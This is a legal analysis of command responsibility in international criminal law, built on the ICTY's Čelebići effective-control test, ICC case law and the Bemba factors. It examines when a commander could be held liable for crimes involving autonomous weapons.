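# Effective control over autonomous weapons: when a commander is able to prevent their crimes

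## Command responsibility and autonomous weapons: the background

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law. It allows a court to convict a military commander when people under his control committed crimes that he knew or should have known about, and he failed to do what he could to prevent the crimes or have the culprits punished. His own wrong is this failure to act, so he need not have ordered the crimes, helped with them or wanted them. The rule is also called superior responsibility because it extends to civilian superiors.

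An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If one destroys a hospital, there may be no soldier who decided to attack it. Lawyers then look up the chain of command for someone who was in charge of the weapon, and command responsibility is an obvious rule to apply to him. But the rule requires control, so his liability depends largely on what he could have done about a machine that was choosing its own targets.

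A commander who launches an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians, or who is aware that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events, is guilty as a perpetrator, without any need to rely on command responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complicated and changing environment, a prosecutor may be unable to show that the commander intended the crime or knew it would happen. Recklessness, meaning that he saw the risk and took it anyway, does not satisfy the International Criminal Court's general requirement of intent and knowledge.

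Writers on these weapons call the result a "responsibility gap", and some propose command responsibility as the way to close it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, is sceptical of the proposal but finds it unsurprising, because prosecutors have often fallen back on the doctrine when they could not prove that a leader took a direct part in the crimes.

### The rule and the texts behind it

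The doctrine took shape in the war crimes trials after the Second World War, including that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. It entered treaty law in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors of responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that he was committing it or was going to, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches by "members of the armed forces under their command and other persons under their control".

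Those two articles place obligations on states. To convict a person, a court needs a provision in its own statute, and most of the law discussed below comes from two such provisions. Article 7(3) of the Statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council set up in 1993, covers crimes "committed by a subordinate". The superior is liable if he knew or had reason to know that the subordinate was about to commit the crimes or had done so, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or to punish the perpetrators.

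Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders and people who effectively act as such. The "forces" must be under the commander's "effective command and control" or "effective authority and control". Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that "command" refers to an officer with a formal appointment and "authority" to someone who runs the troops without one. Article 28 adds a duty to refer the matter to the competent authorities, and it requires that the crimes result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The Yugoslavia tribunal had rejected a causal requirement, and the judges of the International Criminal Court have disagreed about how strict the requirement in Article 28 is.

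For all the differences of wording, the same three elements run through the texts:

1. There is a relationship of control between a superior and subordinates. The superior must have effective control over those who commit the crimes, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići judgment of 2001 defined as the material ability to prevent or punish them.
2. The superior knew of the crimes, or had reason to know.
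3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

The courts differ on what a commander must have known. For the Yugoslavia tribunal, a commander "had reason to know" only if he had information available that put him on notice, though that information could be general. Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute uses "should have known". In the often-cited case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court read this in 2009 as an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing. A commander who never asked can therefore be negligent under the Statute even if he received no reports.

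The law requires only necessary and reasonable measures. A measure is necessary if it is an appropriate way to discharge the duty, and reasonable if it falls within the commander's actual power. Judges' examples include training the troops in the law of war, obtaining reports on whether operations complied with it, issuing orders aimed at the specific crimes, postponing an operation, and suspending violent soldiers. This element depends on control, since nobody can blame a commander for omitting a step he had no means of taking.

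Lawyers have also long disagreed about what a convicted commander is guilty of. In the *Halilović* case of 2005, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held that he is responsible for his failure to act, not for the crime as though he had committed it himself. The gravity of his subordinates' crimes helps determine how serious that failure was. Article 28 is harder to read this way, because it makes the commander responsible "for" the crimes. Spadaro cites a leading commentary on the Rome Statute according to which most scholars and judges now read that word literally. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the reading in *Halilović*. Their preference matters for autonomous weapons because, if the commander is guilty of his own omission, there is less need to find a guilty soldier under his command.

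Everything after this concerns the control element. Knowledge and measures come up only where the argument about control needs them.

### Autonomous weapons and the people who supervise them

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The most usable definition is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...".

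The important word is "select". A missile that steers itself to a tank is not autonomous in this sense if a soldier picked out the tank. The directive also allows the soldier to pick out a particular group, such as this formation of tanks or that flight of aircraft, but choosing a type of target is not enough. So a weapon instructed to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a human chose the model, because the machine selects which tanks to hit. This seems the right place to draw the line for the law of command, since a type of target can include things nobody had in mind when they released the weapon.

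Human supervision comes in degrees, and the usual labels place the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

A weapon has a human in the loop when a person approves each strike. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the missile's seeker onto a vehicle and fires, and the missile then guides itself to it. The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, and they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

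In supervised autonomy, the weapon acts by itself while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships can detect an incoming missile by radar, track it and open fire without an order, but the crew can make it hold fire. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from the special approval by senior officials that most other autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base from sudden or massed attack and that fire at objects, not people.

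With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is on its way. Buchan and Tsagourias use the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that somebody smuggled into the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick. The worm searched the plant's network for certain models of Siemens controller and changed their programming, so that the centrifuges spun too fast for too long and broke. Meanwhile, it showed the plant's staff recorded readings from normal operation. Natanz had no connection to the wider internet, so whoever released Stuxnet could not reach it afterwards. The example is imperfect because nobody used Stuxnet in an armed conflict, and the American directive leaves out cyber weapons. But it does show operators unable to intervene after releasing a weapon, and reports of autonomous strikes in Ukraine have raised the same questions about weapons that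 kill people.

These degrees describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Some systems have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and a commander can choose between them for a given mission. The directive, however, sorts weapons by design. It defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can meet this definition and still leave its operator unable to stop a particular attack in time, so a criminal court has to ask what the operator could have done on the day, with the screen and the seconds he had.

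The American definitions may change. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike. If the department adopts that view, more commanders will be in charge of something it calls an autonomous weapon.

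### Who stands between the commander and the target

An army captain's company might have a drone that searches for rocket launchers and attacks the ones it finds. The sergeant who operates it knows that its software mistakes farm trucks for launchers, and he sends it over a village on market day because he wants the villagers dead. The sergeant has used the drone to commit a war crime, and the captain is in the traditional position of a commander whose subordinate has committed one. A court would ask whether the sergeant obeyed the captain's orders, and whether the captain could have taken the drone away from him or had him arrested. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility applies here, as does Spadaro.

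In a different case, the captain marks out a search area himself and releases the drone in good faith, but its software misclassifies a school bus as a rocket launcher. No human wanted the bus hit or selected it as a target. Because only the drone was below the captain in the choice of target, a court would have to treat it as his subordinate to apply command responsibility to him directly.

Having a human supervisor does not always settle which of the two cases applies. Suppose the sergeant is watching the drone's video feed and can press a button to stop the attack. If he recognises the bus and deliberately lets the attack continue, there is at least a human wrongdoer to investigate, though whether his inaction is itself a war crime is a further question. If the feed gives him no hint of a bus, the case looks much like the one with no sergeant.

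Scholars dispute whether a machine can be a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias think it can. Their article is about cyber weapons, but its reasoning also applies to autonomous weapons generally. Soldiers make independent decisions too, and they count as subordinates because they work within an organised system of command that limits those decisions. The same is true of an autonomous weapon. Spadaro replies that the relationship of superior and subordinate exists only between people. She argues that control over a tool is different in kind from control over a person, since commanders direct, restrict and withdraw every weapon in the arsenal, including rifles, which nobody calls subordinates.

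Control matters on both sides of this dispute, but in different ways. If machines can be subordinates, control is the first element of the offence, and the court asks whether the captain had effective control over the drone. For Buchan and Tsagourias, the answer depends on how its makers programmed it, how it is meant to operate, and how far the captain could supervise and override it.

If machines cannot be subordinates, the captain is not the drone's superior, however reliably he can stop it. The question is then whether the people involved can be held responsible. A person can be blamed only for a wrongful act he could have avoided. Spadaro concludes that an operator who could not have stopped the weapon, because he was out of the loop or because its workings were opaque to him, cannot fairly be held responsible for what it did. The murderous sergeant can still be blamed, because he could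 have left the drone on the ground. On Spadaro's reading, a commander's liability also requires a complete crime by a human subordinate, including intent, so the commander is not liable if the operator committed no crime.

So whether there is a crime at all depends partly on what the operator could have stopped, and the commander's liability for it depends partly on what he himself could have stopped. According to Spadaro, the commander can do quite a lot to prevent crimes. He can make sure that operators know how the weapon fails and how to switch it off, restrict where and for how long they use it, and require reports after each attack.

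Those reports can change the commander's legal position. The first time a weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, the operator probably lacked the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. If so, the commander is not liable either. After that, both are on notice. If the operator uses the same faulty weapon again with the state of mind that the crime requires, the commander who allowed it is responsible for failing to prevent a crime he knew or should have known would happen. To avoid liability, he may have to withdraw the weapon until someone reprograms it.

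## The Čelebići judgment and its test of effective control

The definition of effective control comes from a case about a prison camp. In the spring of 1992, Serb forces blocked the roads from the Bosnian town of Konjic to Sarajevo and Mostar. The town's defenders were the local Territorial Defence, the police and a Bosnian Croat force, the HVO. In late May they attacked Serb-held villages along the roads and arrested many residents. Konjic had few cells, so they took the prisoners to a former Yugoslav army depot outside the village of Čelebići.

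According to the trial judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY (1998), at one stage more than 240 prisoners sat in rows on the floor of a metal hangar, which became extremely hot during the day. At least 80 were packed into a tunnel 1.5 metres wide with very little air. Guards and other camp staff beat, tortured and killed prisoners. The judges never fully established who controlled the camp. The police, the HVO and later the Territorial Defence all supplied guards, and each force answered to its own superiors.

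Four men stood trial. Zdravko Mucić was the camp's alleged commander, Hazim Delić his deputy and Esad Landžo a guard. Zejnil Delalić co-ordinated the local war effort and later commanded a military formation, and the prosecutors alleged that he also had authority over the camp. According to the ICTY's *Statement of the Trial Chamber at the Judgement Hearing* (1998), no international court had explained command responsibility since the cases that followed the Second World War.

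The trial judges convicted Mucić as a superior for crimes including nine killings and the torture of six prisoners, and sentenced him to seven years. They sentenced Delić to twenty years and Landžo to fifteen for crimes they had committed themselves, but held that Delić was not a superior. They acquitted Delalić of all charges.

The three convicted men and the prosecutors all appealed. In the appeal judgment, the ICTY's *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001), the judges upheld all the findings about who was a superior. A court would have to start from their reasons if the alleged subordinate were a machine.

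### Mucić, a commander without an appointment

Nobody could produce a document appointing Mucić to run the camp. His lawyers argued that without formal authority he had no duty to keep order there. On appeal they added that someone who commands in fact can be held liable only if he has the same kind of control as someone with an official post. They said a looser standard would come too close to liability without fault.

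The trial judges looked at what Mucić did. He had an office in the camp and a complete list of the prisoners, and he helped decide whom to hold and whom to release. Delić told the prisoners that Mucić was the commander. One witness remembered that guards stopped mistreating two prisoners when they heard Mucić was coming. Mucić admitted visiting the camp daily from 20 May and having authority from 27 July.

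To show that Mucić had tried to protect the prisoners, his own lawyers told the court that he had ordered the guards not to mistreat anyone, and that discipline was far better when he was there. The ICTY's trial judges treated this as a concession, because if discipline improved whenever Mucić was present, he had authority over the guards.

On appeal, Mucić attributed his good deeds to compassion and strength of character rather than command. The appeal judges answered that a compassionate act can still be evidence of power. This seems right, since a man who can get a prisoner released has some power over the prison, whatever his motive. Mucić also pointed out that, on the prosecutors' theory, his authority came from Delalić, whom the court had acquitted. This argument failed too, because he had in fact exercised authority over the guards, whatever its source.

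Authority is de jure if it comes from a formal appointment and de facto if someone holds it without one. The ICTY's appeal judges accepted both, because many recent wars have involved self-proclaimed governments and armies with hastily organised command structures. If courts required a formal appointment, the people who ran those armies would escape the law. But the judges partly agreed with Mucić's lawyers, holding that a de facto superior must have "substantially similar powers of control" to those of an appointed one.

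### What a title proves

The trial judges found that Delić was the deputy commander, that he organised the camp's daily activities and that the guards feared him, but they still did not think he was a superior. The guards may have feared him because he was intimidating and took part in the abuse himself. Landžo testified that he had carried out all of Delić's orders, partly from fear and partly because he believed he had to, but the judges did not find Landžo credible. They also did not find it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Delić had ordered the guards to beat anyone.

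The appeal judges asked only whether a reasonable court could have reached the trial court's conclusion, and held that it could. The case is good authority for the rule that a title is not enough, but another court might have convicted Delić as a superior on similar evidence.

A commander's formal title is still evidence of effective control, but the tribunal took several years to settle how much weight it carries. In 2001, the appeal judges wrote that a court "may presume" that formal power results in effective control unless there is proof to the contrary. Prosecutors later argued that this was a true legal presumption, which would require the accused to disprove his control.

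In two appeals in 2008, the judges rejected the reading that the Čelebići judgment relieved the prosecutor of proving effective control. In *Hadžihasanović and Kubura*, they explained that the judgment had not reversed the burden of proof. In *Orić*, they conceded that their earlier language might have suggested a presumption of control, but held that none exists. Formal authority is only some evidence of control, and the prosecutor must prove the control itself beyond reasonable doubt. *Presumption of effective control*, part of the case-law database of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, the successor to the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, contains extracts from both appeals.

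A commander can have formal authority over a subordinate without having effective control, as in the case of Vidoje Blagojević, a Bosnian Serb brigade commander. He was officially in command of every member of his brigade, including an officer named Momir Nikolić, but the trial judges found that he lacked effective control over Nikolić.

A presumption that shifted the burden of proof to the defendant would be especially hard on an officer in charge of autonomous weapons. He would have to prove that he could not have stopped a particular strike, and whether he could have might depend on software he had no means of inspecting. As the law stands, his formal command of a drone squadron helps the prosecutor's case, but the prosecutor must still show what the officer could have done.

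### Delalić and "substantial influence"

Delalić had returned from Austria shortly before the fighting began, with money, business contacts and enthusiasm. He procured equipment for the defence of Konjic and went to Zagreb to buy weapons. On 18 May 1992, the town's War Presidency, a civilian body governing in place of the municipal assembly, appointed him "co-ordinator" between itself and the armed forces. The prosecutors argued that in such a fluid situation an influential man with this job could become a leading commander. The trial judges thought co-ordination meant mediating between institutions. On 30 July he took over a military formation called Tactical Group 1, but the Čelebići camp was not part of it.

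The evidence that Delalić ran the camp was poor. A general had signed a document that described him as directly responsible for it. In court, the general admitted that he had never checked this, and testified that Delalić had no authority over the camp. A video also played up Delalić's importance in the war, but the man who wrote its commentary admitted that he had exaggerated to counter a smear campaign in the Croatian press.

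So the prosecutors needed a wider rule. They argued on appeal that a superior can be anyone with substantial influence over the perpetrator or his unit. The argument has some moral appeal. Someone as well regarded as Delalić might have made a difference by protesting loudly enough, and it's uncomfortable that the law of command asks nothing of him. But the appeal judges had to decide whether customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, had ever made influence a basis for this kind of guilt. They went through the post-war precedents:

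- In the *Hostage* case, an American tribunal in Nuremberg held that the commander of an occupied territory can be responsible for crimes by troops outside his command. The appeal judges confined this to occupation, where a commander has wider duties to keep order.
- The Tokyo tribunal convicted General Akira Muto, Yamashita's chief of staff in the Philippines, after noting that he was in a position "to influence policy". It was unclear whether he was guilty of failing to stop the atrocities or of helping to make the policy behind them. Another American tribunal had held that a chief of staff has no command authority and can only bring crimes to his general's attention.
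- In the *Roechling* case, a court in the French zone of Germany convicted a steelworks manager over the abuse of forced labourers. He was the owner's son-in-law, which suggests influence. The appeal judges thought that the conviction rested on the powers he had as works manager.
- The Tokyo tribunal also convicted Koki Hirota, Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanking, because he had not insisted in cabinet on immediate action to stop it.

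Hirota's conviction is the one that is hard to reconcile with the appeal judges' ruling, because he seems to have had little power beyond persuasion. The judges described the conviction but did not resolve this difficulty. They concluded that state practice and court decisions did not sufficiently support the prosecutors' theory, not that there was no support at all. Requiring sufficient support seems reasonable for a rule under which people can be imprisoned.

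The prosecutors also weakened their own position at the hearing by suggesting that influence would count if it gave a person the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Influence would then add nothing to the test of effective control, because a superior who can stop his subordinates by influence alone already has effective control over them.

Many people influence what an autonomous weapon does. An engineer may have persuaded the army to buy it, and a staff officer may have recommended the search area. If neither could have stopped the strike or had anyone punished, neither counts as a superior under the Čelebići judgment. They could still be guilty in some other way, for example as accomplices.

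### How control can work, and how far it reaches

The prosecutors also complained, wrongly, that the trial judges had required a direct chain of command. Their brief quoted the relevant passage but left out a reference to "direct or indirect control". The ICTY's appeal judges confirmed that control can run through intermediaries and informal hierarchies if it is effective. The trial judges had taken an example from the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I. If local civilians threaten prisoners of war, the commander responsible for the prisoners must step in, even though the civilians are not officially under his authority.

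Several people can also control the same subordinates. The IRMCT's *Superior-subordinate relationship*, another collection of extracts from the database, includes two appeal judgments to this effect. In one, Ildéphonse Nizeyimana, a Rwandan army officer, tried to show that another officer, rather than he, had the power to prevent or punish the crimes. The judges replied that such power is not necessarily exclusive.

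In paragraph 256 of the appeal judgment, the judges included the words "however that control is exercised" in their definition of effective control. They repeated the point in paragraph 266, noting that customary law does not precisely define the means of control. Their wording is not limited to spoken orders and military discipline, although they were thinking of civilian leaders and improvised armies and had no reason to consider software.

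Suppose a captain can lock his drone crews' consoles from headquarters, and one crew is about to bomb a column of refugees. He could order them over the radio to stop, or press a key to lock them out. It would be strange to count the order as control but not the key, especially as the key is more likely to work. The judges did not have such a case before them, but it's hard to see a good objection to extending what they wrote to cover it.

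With this phrase, the judges left open how someone controls a subordinate, but they did not settle who or what can be a subordinate. Locking a console is a way of controlling the crew, who are clearly the captain's subordinates. If he sends an abort signal to a drone that has no crew, the phrase covers this only if the drone itself can be a subordinate, as Buchan and Tsagourias believe and Spadaro denies.

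The trial judges also warned against convicting people where the link of control is "absent or too remote". The appeal judges quoted the warning with approval, but neither court said how remote is too remote. An earlier case, which the appeal judges cited, gives some idea. Zlatko Aleksovski, a civilian, was the warden of Kaonik prison in Bosnia, and the tribunal held that he was the superior of its guards. Armed HVO soldiers also forced their way into the prison, and the guards were unable to stop them. The court did not find that Aleksovski controlled those soldiers. So a person can be the superior of some wrongdoers in a building but not others, and a court has to consider each group separately.

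### "Prevent and punish" or "prevent or punish"

The trial judges defined effective control as the material ability to "prevent and punish" the crimes. The appeal judges quoted this definition and agreed with it. But elsewhere in their judgment, they themselves repeatedly wrote "prevent or punish", and they never commented on the change.

Taken literally, the trial wording requires two abilities and the appeal wording only one. The difference matters for a major whose patrol murders some villagers while out of radio contact in the mountains. He cannot stop the murders, but he can have the soldiers arrested when they return. It also matters for a colonel who has borrowed a company from another brigade for an attack. He can call off the attack at any moment, but only the company's own brigade can discipline its members. Both officers are superiors if one ability is enough, but neither is if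 the test requires both.

The appeal wording fits the tribunal's Statute better, because Article 7(3) covers a superior who failed to prevent the crimes *or* to punish them. The appeal judges tied liability to a superior's failure to use the abilities he has, so the major would not be answerable for things he couldn't do. He would be guilty if he let the soldiers go unpunished, but not for failing to stop them by radio.

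The trial judges may not have meant their "and" strictly, since elsewhere they wrote that a commander can be liable if he fails to "prevent or punish". They also cited the post-war trial of the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda, whose judges had refused to separate operational authority from administrative authority. The Toyoda judges thought the battle commander had to be responsible for discipline in battle, whether or not he had the formal power to take disciplinary action. On that reasoning, the colonel with the borrowed company could not leave discipline to somebody else.

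The ability to punish also covers more than the power to put someone on trial. The Čelebići appeal judges quoted the trial judgment in *Blaškić*, according to which a commander's material ability may consist of submitting reports to the authorities so that they can take proper measures. An officer who cannot put anyone on trial may therefore still meet the test. The test can also be met by the ability to prevent crimes alone, which matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because a drone cannot be court-martialled.

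### Able to stop a crime, but nobody's superior

Being a superior requires more than the material ability to stop a crime. In paragraph 303, the appeal judges imagined two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom can stop the other through force of personality or physical strength. That guard can in practice prevent his colleague's crimes, but he is not his colleague's superior. The judges did not think that the doctrine was meant for people of completely equal status. A guard whose failure to act encouraged the crime might instead be guilty of aiding and abetting it.

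Prosecutors charged Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander, over killings in the village of Grabovica. In the 2007 appeal judgment in his case, the judges observed that a police officer may be able to prevent and punish crimes throughout his district without being the superior of every criminal in it. They applied the same reasoning to Halilović. Even if he could have helped to investigate or punish the killers, that ability would amount to effective control only if it resulted from their being subordinate to him.

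Other decisions in the IRMCT's collection take the same approach. In 2003, appeal judges held that prosecutors cannot use this rule to charge a commander with crimes his soldiers committed before he took over, even though he might well be able to punish them. In 2011, judges in a Rwandan case found that civilian attackers had co-ordinated with soldiers, but held that this did not make them subordinates of the soldiers' commander, Anatole Nsengiyumva.

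So the prosecutor has to prove both that the accused stood above the perpetrators in a hierarchy, formal or informal, and that this position gave him the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.

This is somewhat circular, because courts recognise an informal hierarchy largely by looking at who could control whom, and then require the control to come from the hierarchy. In the case of Augustin Bizimungu, a former chief of staff of the Rwandan army, the trial judges made no explicit finding that a militia was subordinate to him. In 2014 the appeal judges held that the trial judges had found this implicitly, on the same facts they had used to find effective control. In practice, then, the requirement of a hierarchy seems mainly to exclude obvious outsiders, such as the police officer.

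People who do not command an autonomous weapon may also be able to stop it. An enemy officer with a radio jammer may be the only person who can bring a drone down before it hits a school, but nobody would call him its commander. The same is true of a technician in another unit who happens to know the shutdown code.

The captain who launched the drone is harder to classify. His ability to recall it does come from his position, since the army issued him the drone and its codes. But that makes him its superior only if a machine can be a subordinate. The Čelebići judgment cannot settle that question, because the judges had only human subordinates in mind.

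### Other legal tests of control

*Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) lists six uses of the word "control" in international criminal law alone, three in definitions of crimes and three in rules about who is accountable. Two tests of control are especially easy to confuse with the one in the Čelebići judgment.

The law of state responsibility has a different test that is also called "effective control". It helps to decide whether a state must answer for what an armed group did. The classic case is *Nicaragua*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, even if they depended heavily on its support. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations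 in which they committed the crimes. The Čelebići test concerns who was able to prevent or punish a crime, rather than who was running the operation.

The *Nicaragua* test also came up in the Čelebići trial. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict, so the lawyers argued about whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The defence relied on *Nicaragua*. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), the summary the presiding judge read out in court, explains that the appeal judges applied a looser standard called "overall control". Anyone who quotes the Čelebići judgment on "control" should therefore check which kind of control the judges were discussing.

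A state need not have had effective control over its army to be responsible for what the army does. It may therefore owe reparation for a strike by one of its drones even if no commander could have stopped the drone.

"Control over the crime" is a way of deciding who counts as a perpetrator. Judges at the International Criminal Court use it to interpret Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who commit a crime jointly with others. Rikhof and Cocan describe such a person as someone who may be far from the scene but controls the offence or is the mastermind behind it. The court usually requires a contribution so essential to the common plan that the person could have frustrated the crime by withholding it. This resembles a superior's ability to prevent a crime, except that a superior does so by restraining other people rather than by withholding his own contribution.

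The tests can give different results in the same case. Suppose a government gives armed drones to a rebel army in a neighbouring country and trains the crews, but leaves the rebels to choose their own operations. One crew plans with a local arms dealer to bomb a market, and the dealer supplies the only bombs that fit the drone. The rebel colonel in charge of the crew hears about the plan. He could ground the drone with a phone call, but he does nothing.

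The colonel had effective control over the crew in the Čelebići sense, so he was their superior. He had no control over the crime, because he was not part of the plan and contributed nothing essential to it. The arms dealer commanded nobody, but he had control over the crime because the crew could not have bombed the market without him. The government had no effective control of the operation, so under the *Nicaragua* test the bombing was not its act, though the government may have broken other rules by supplying the drones.

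## The evidence of control, for soldiers and for machines

A court that applies the Čelebići test has to work out, usually years after a crime, what a commander could have done about it. Judges rely on indicators of control, which are facts about the commander and his troops, such as his power to dismiss an officer or their obedience to an earlier ceasefire order.

The leading statement on indicators comes from the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. He argued that a prosecutor must prove both that the accused could issue orders and that his troops followed them. In paragraph 69 of their 2004 judgment, the appeal judges treated obedience as another example of control. They added that indicators are "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law" and serve only to show that the accused had the power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to start proceedings against the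 suspects. IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, another part of its case-law database, contains this passage and several later judgments that rely on it.

In the *Popović* appeal of 2015, the judges said that there is no definitive list of indicators of effective control. A court can therefore consider evidence that nobody had in mind in the 1990s, such as the strength of the radio link between a drone and its ground station. But the evidence must still be relevant to the commander's power to prevent or punish crimes. In *Hadžihasanović and Kubura*, the appeal judges refused to infer that a general controlled a group of foreign fighters from the fact that no one else had authority over them, because control cannot be proved "by process of elimination". Similarly, even if nobody else could have stopped a weapon without a crew, the captain may not have been able to stop it either.

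### Orders, and whether anyone follows them

Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik on 6 December 1991. He complained on appeal that the trial judges had based their finding of control on his ability to issue orders and negotiate with the other side. He said every officer can do these things, so anyone in a chain of command could be convicted on that basis.

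In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2008), the appeal judges agreed that the authority to issue orders does not automatically establish control. A court should also consider what kind of orders the commander could give, in what capacity he gave them, and whether his troops carried them out. But the trial judges had found, beyond what Strugar admitted, that he could order units two levels below him to cease fire, forbid attacks on particular targets, and move units from one commander to another, and that his troops followed his orders.

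The ICTY judges then raised evidence against Strugar's control that he had overlooked. He had issued several orders against shelling Dubrovnik or its Old Town, and his troops had disobeyed them in November 1991. The trial judges had also heard evidence of unauthorised firing, refusals to carry out orders, looting, arson and drinking. All this was clearly relevant, but the appeal judges upheld the finding of control. They understood the trial judges to have found that Strugar chose not to act on the earlier disobedience, and they noted that his troops did follow his orders "where it was important to him". So a commander who tolerates disobedience can't expect a court to accept it as proof that he lacked control.

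This reasoning applies only partly to a machine, which cannot tell which of its commander's orders he really means. The nearest equivalent is an officer who knows that his drones keep straying over a town and leaves the fault unrepaired. The straying is poor evidence that he lacked control if he could have had the fault repaired or grounded the drones, but much better evidence if nobody could have found the fault.

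Other cases show how much obedience a court looks for. The appeal judges in the case of Sefer Halilović, the Bosnian army commander, accepted that his orders had not been followed and that this weighed against control. Ephrem Setako, a lieutenant colonel in Rwanda's defence ministry, was responsible for ordering killings on two days in 1994. That was not enough to make him the killers' superior, because people may obey someone on a particular occasion without being under his effective control. The judges had more evidence of control in the case of Grégoire Ndahimana, a Rwandan mayor. He had told a policeman to escort a Tutsi refugee to safety, posted others to guard a convent and a health centre, and demoted a brigadier, and the police had complied each time.

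Naser Orić, the Bosnian commander in Srebrenica, benefited from evidence that Mirzet Halilović of the military police (not the Halilović of the earlier case) was unreliable. The question was whether Orić controlled him. In paragraph 159 of the 2008 appeal judgment, the judges said that a person's erratic behaviour is irrelevant if he was clearly a subordinate. If that is unclear, the behaviour can help to show whether the accused was able to prevent or punish that person's crimes.

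This distinction is hard to apply, because control is a large part of what makes someone a superior. The *Popović* judges put it better in an extract that the IRMCT also includes, saying that assessing material ability means considering everything that might impede a superior from preventing or punishing crimes. If a drone fails to respond to one abort command in five, a court needs to know this, whether or not it is already satisfied that somebody commanded the drone.

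### The factors from the Bemba trial

The trial judges in the Bemba case at the International Criminal Court (2016) listed ten factors that may indicate control and three that may indicate a lack of it. A majority of the appeal judges at the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the trial judgment and acquitted Bemba, so the case isn't an example of a successful prosecution. The list is still useful because the trial judges took nearly every item from the decisions of other tribunals.

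The Case Matrix Network, which provides legal information to war crimes lawyers, reproduces an earlier list from the same case. The eight factors on that list all concerned rank, orders, personnel and the movement of troops. The trial judges merged some of them and added weapons, money, negotiations and ideology, relying partly on a case from Sierra Leone.

Buchan and Tsagourias say the trial judges counted a fourth factor against control, the presence of intermediaries who prevent the commander from exercising it. The judges' own list in paragraph 190 does not include this factor. In paragraph 184 they called it "immaterial" whether there are intermediary subordinates between the commander and the perpetrators, as long as he has effective control. The two positions are compatible, because an intermediary can pass on a commander's orders or block them. The table includes the fourth factor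 but marks it as an addition.

| Factor | Equivalent for an autonomous weapon | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| **For control** | | |
| 1. Official position and actual tasks | The officer's posting, and whether he really planned and ran the weapon's missions | Yes |
| 2. Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | Power to launch the weapon and set its area, target type and time limit | With a technical counterpart |
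| 3. Capacity to ensure compliance, and whether troops followed orders | Tested reliability in conditions like those of the mission | With a technical counterpart |
| 4. Capacity to reassign units or change the command structure | Ability to transfer the weapon to another crew or ground station | With a technical counterpart |
| 5. Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to start investigations | Replacing the weapon, taking it out of service, having a fault investigated | In part: promotion and discipline drop out |
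| 6. Authority to send forces into battle and withdraw them at any moment | Launch, recall, abort and deactivation | With a technical counterpart |
| 7. Independent access to the means of war, such as weapons and communications | Possession of the munitions, ground station and access codes | Yes |
| 8. Control over finances | None, since a machine doesn't work for pay | No |
| 9. Capacity to negotiate for the group | None | No |
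| 10. Representing the group's ideology, with a public profile | None | No |
| **Against control** | | |
| 1. Another authority has exclusive control | Only another headquarters can command or stop the weapon | Yes |
| 2. Disregard of orders | The weapon receives a command but does not carry it out | With a technical counterpart |
| 3. A weak or malfunctioning chain of command | A lost or jammed link, or a crew that does not report to the commander | With a technical counterpart |
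| 4. Intermediaries who prevent control (added by Buchan and Tsagourias) | Programmers without whom the commander cannot change or stop the weapon | Yes, if they really do stand in his way |

Buchan and Tsagourias claim that most of the factors apply to autonomous cyber weapons. They argue that a commander can in principle give such a weapon orders, change its operations, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it. They don't go through the factors individually, but by count the table supports their claim. Of the ten factors for control, two apply unchanged, four have a technical counterpart, one applies in part and three do not apply.

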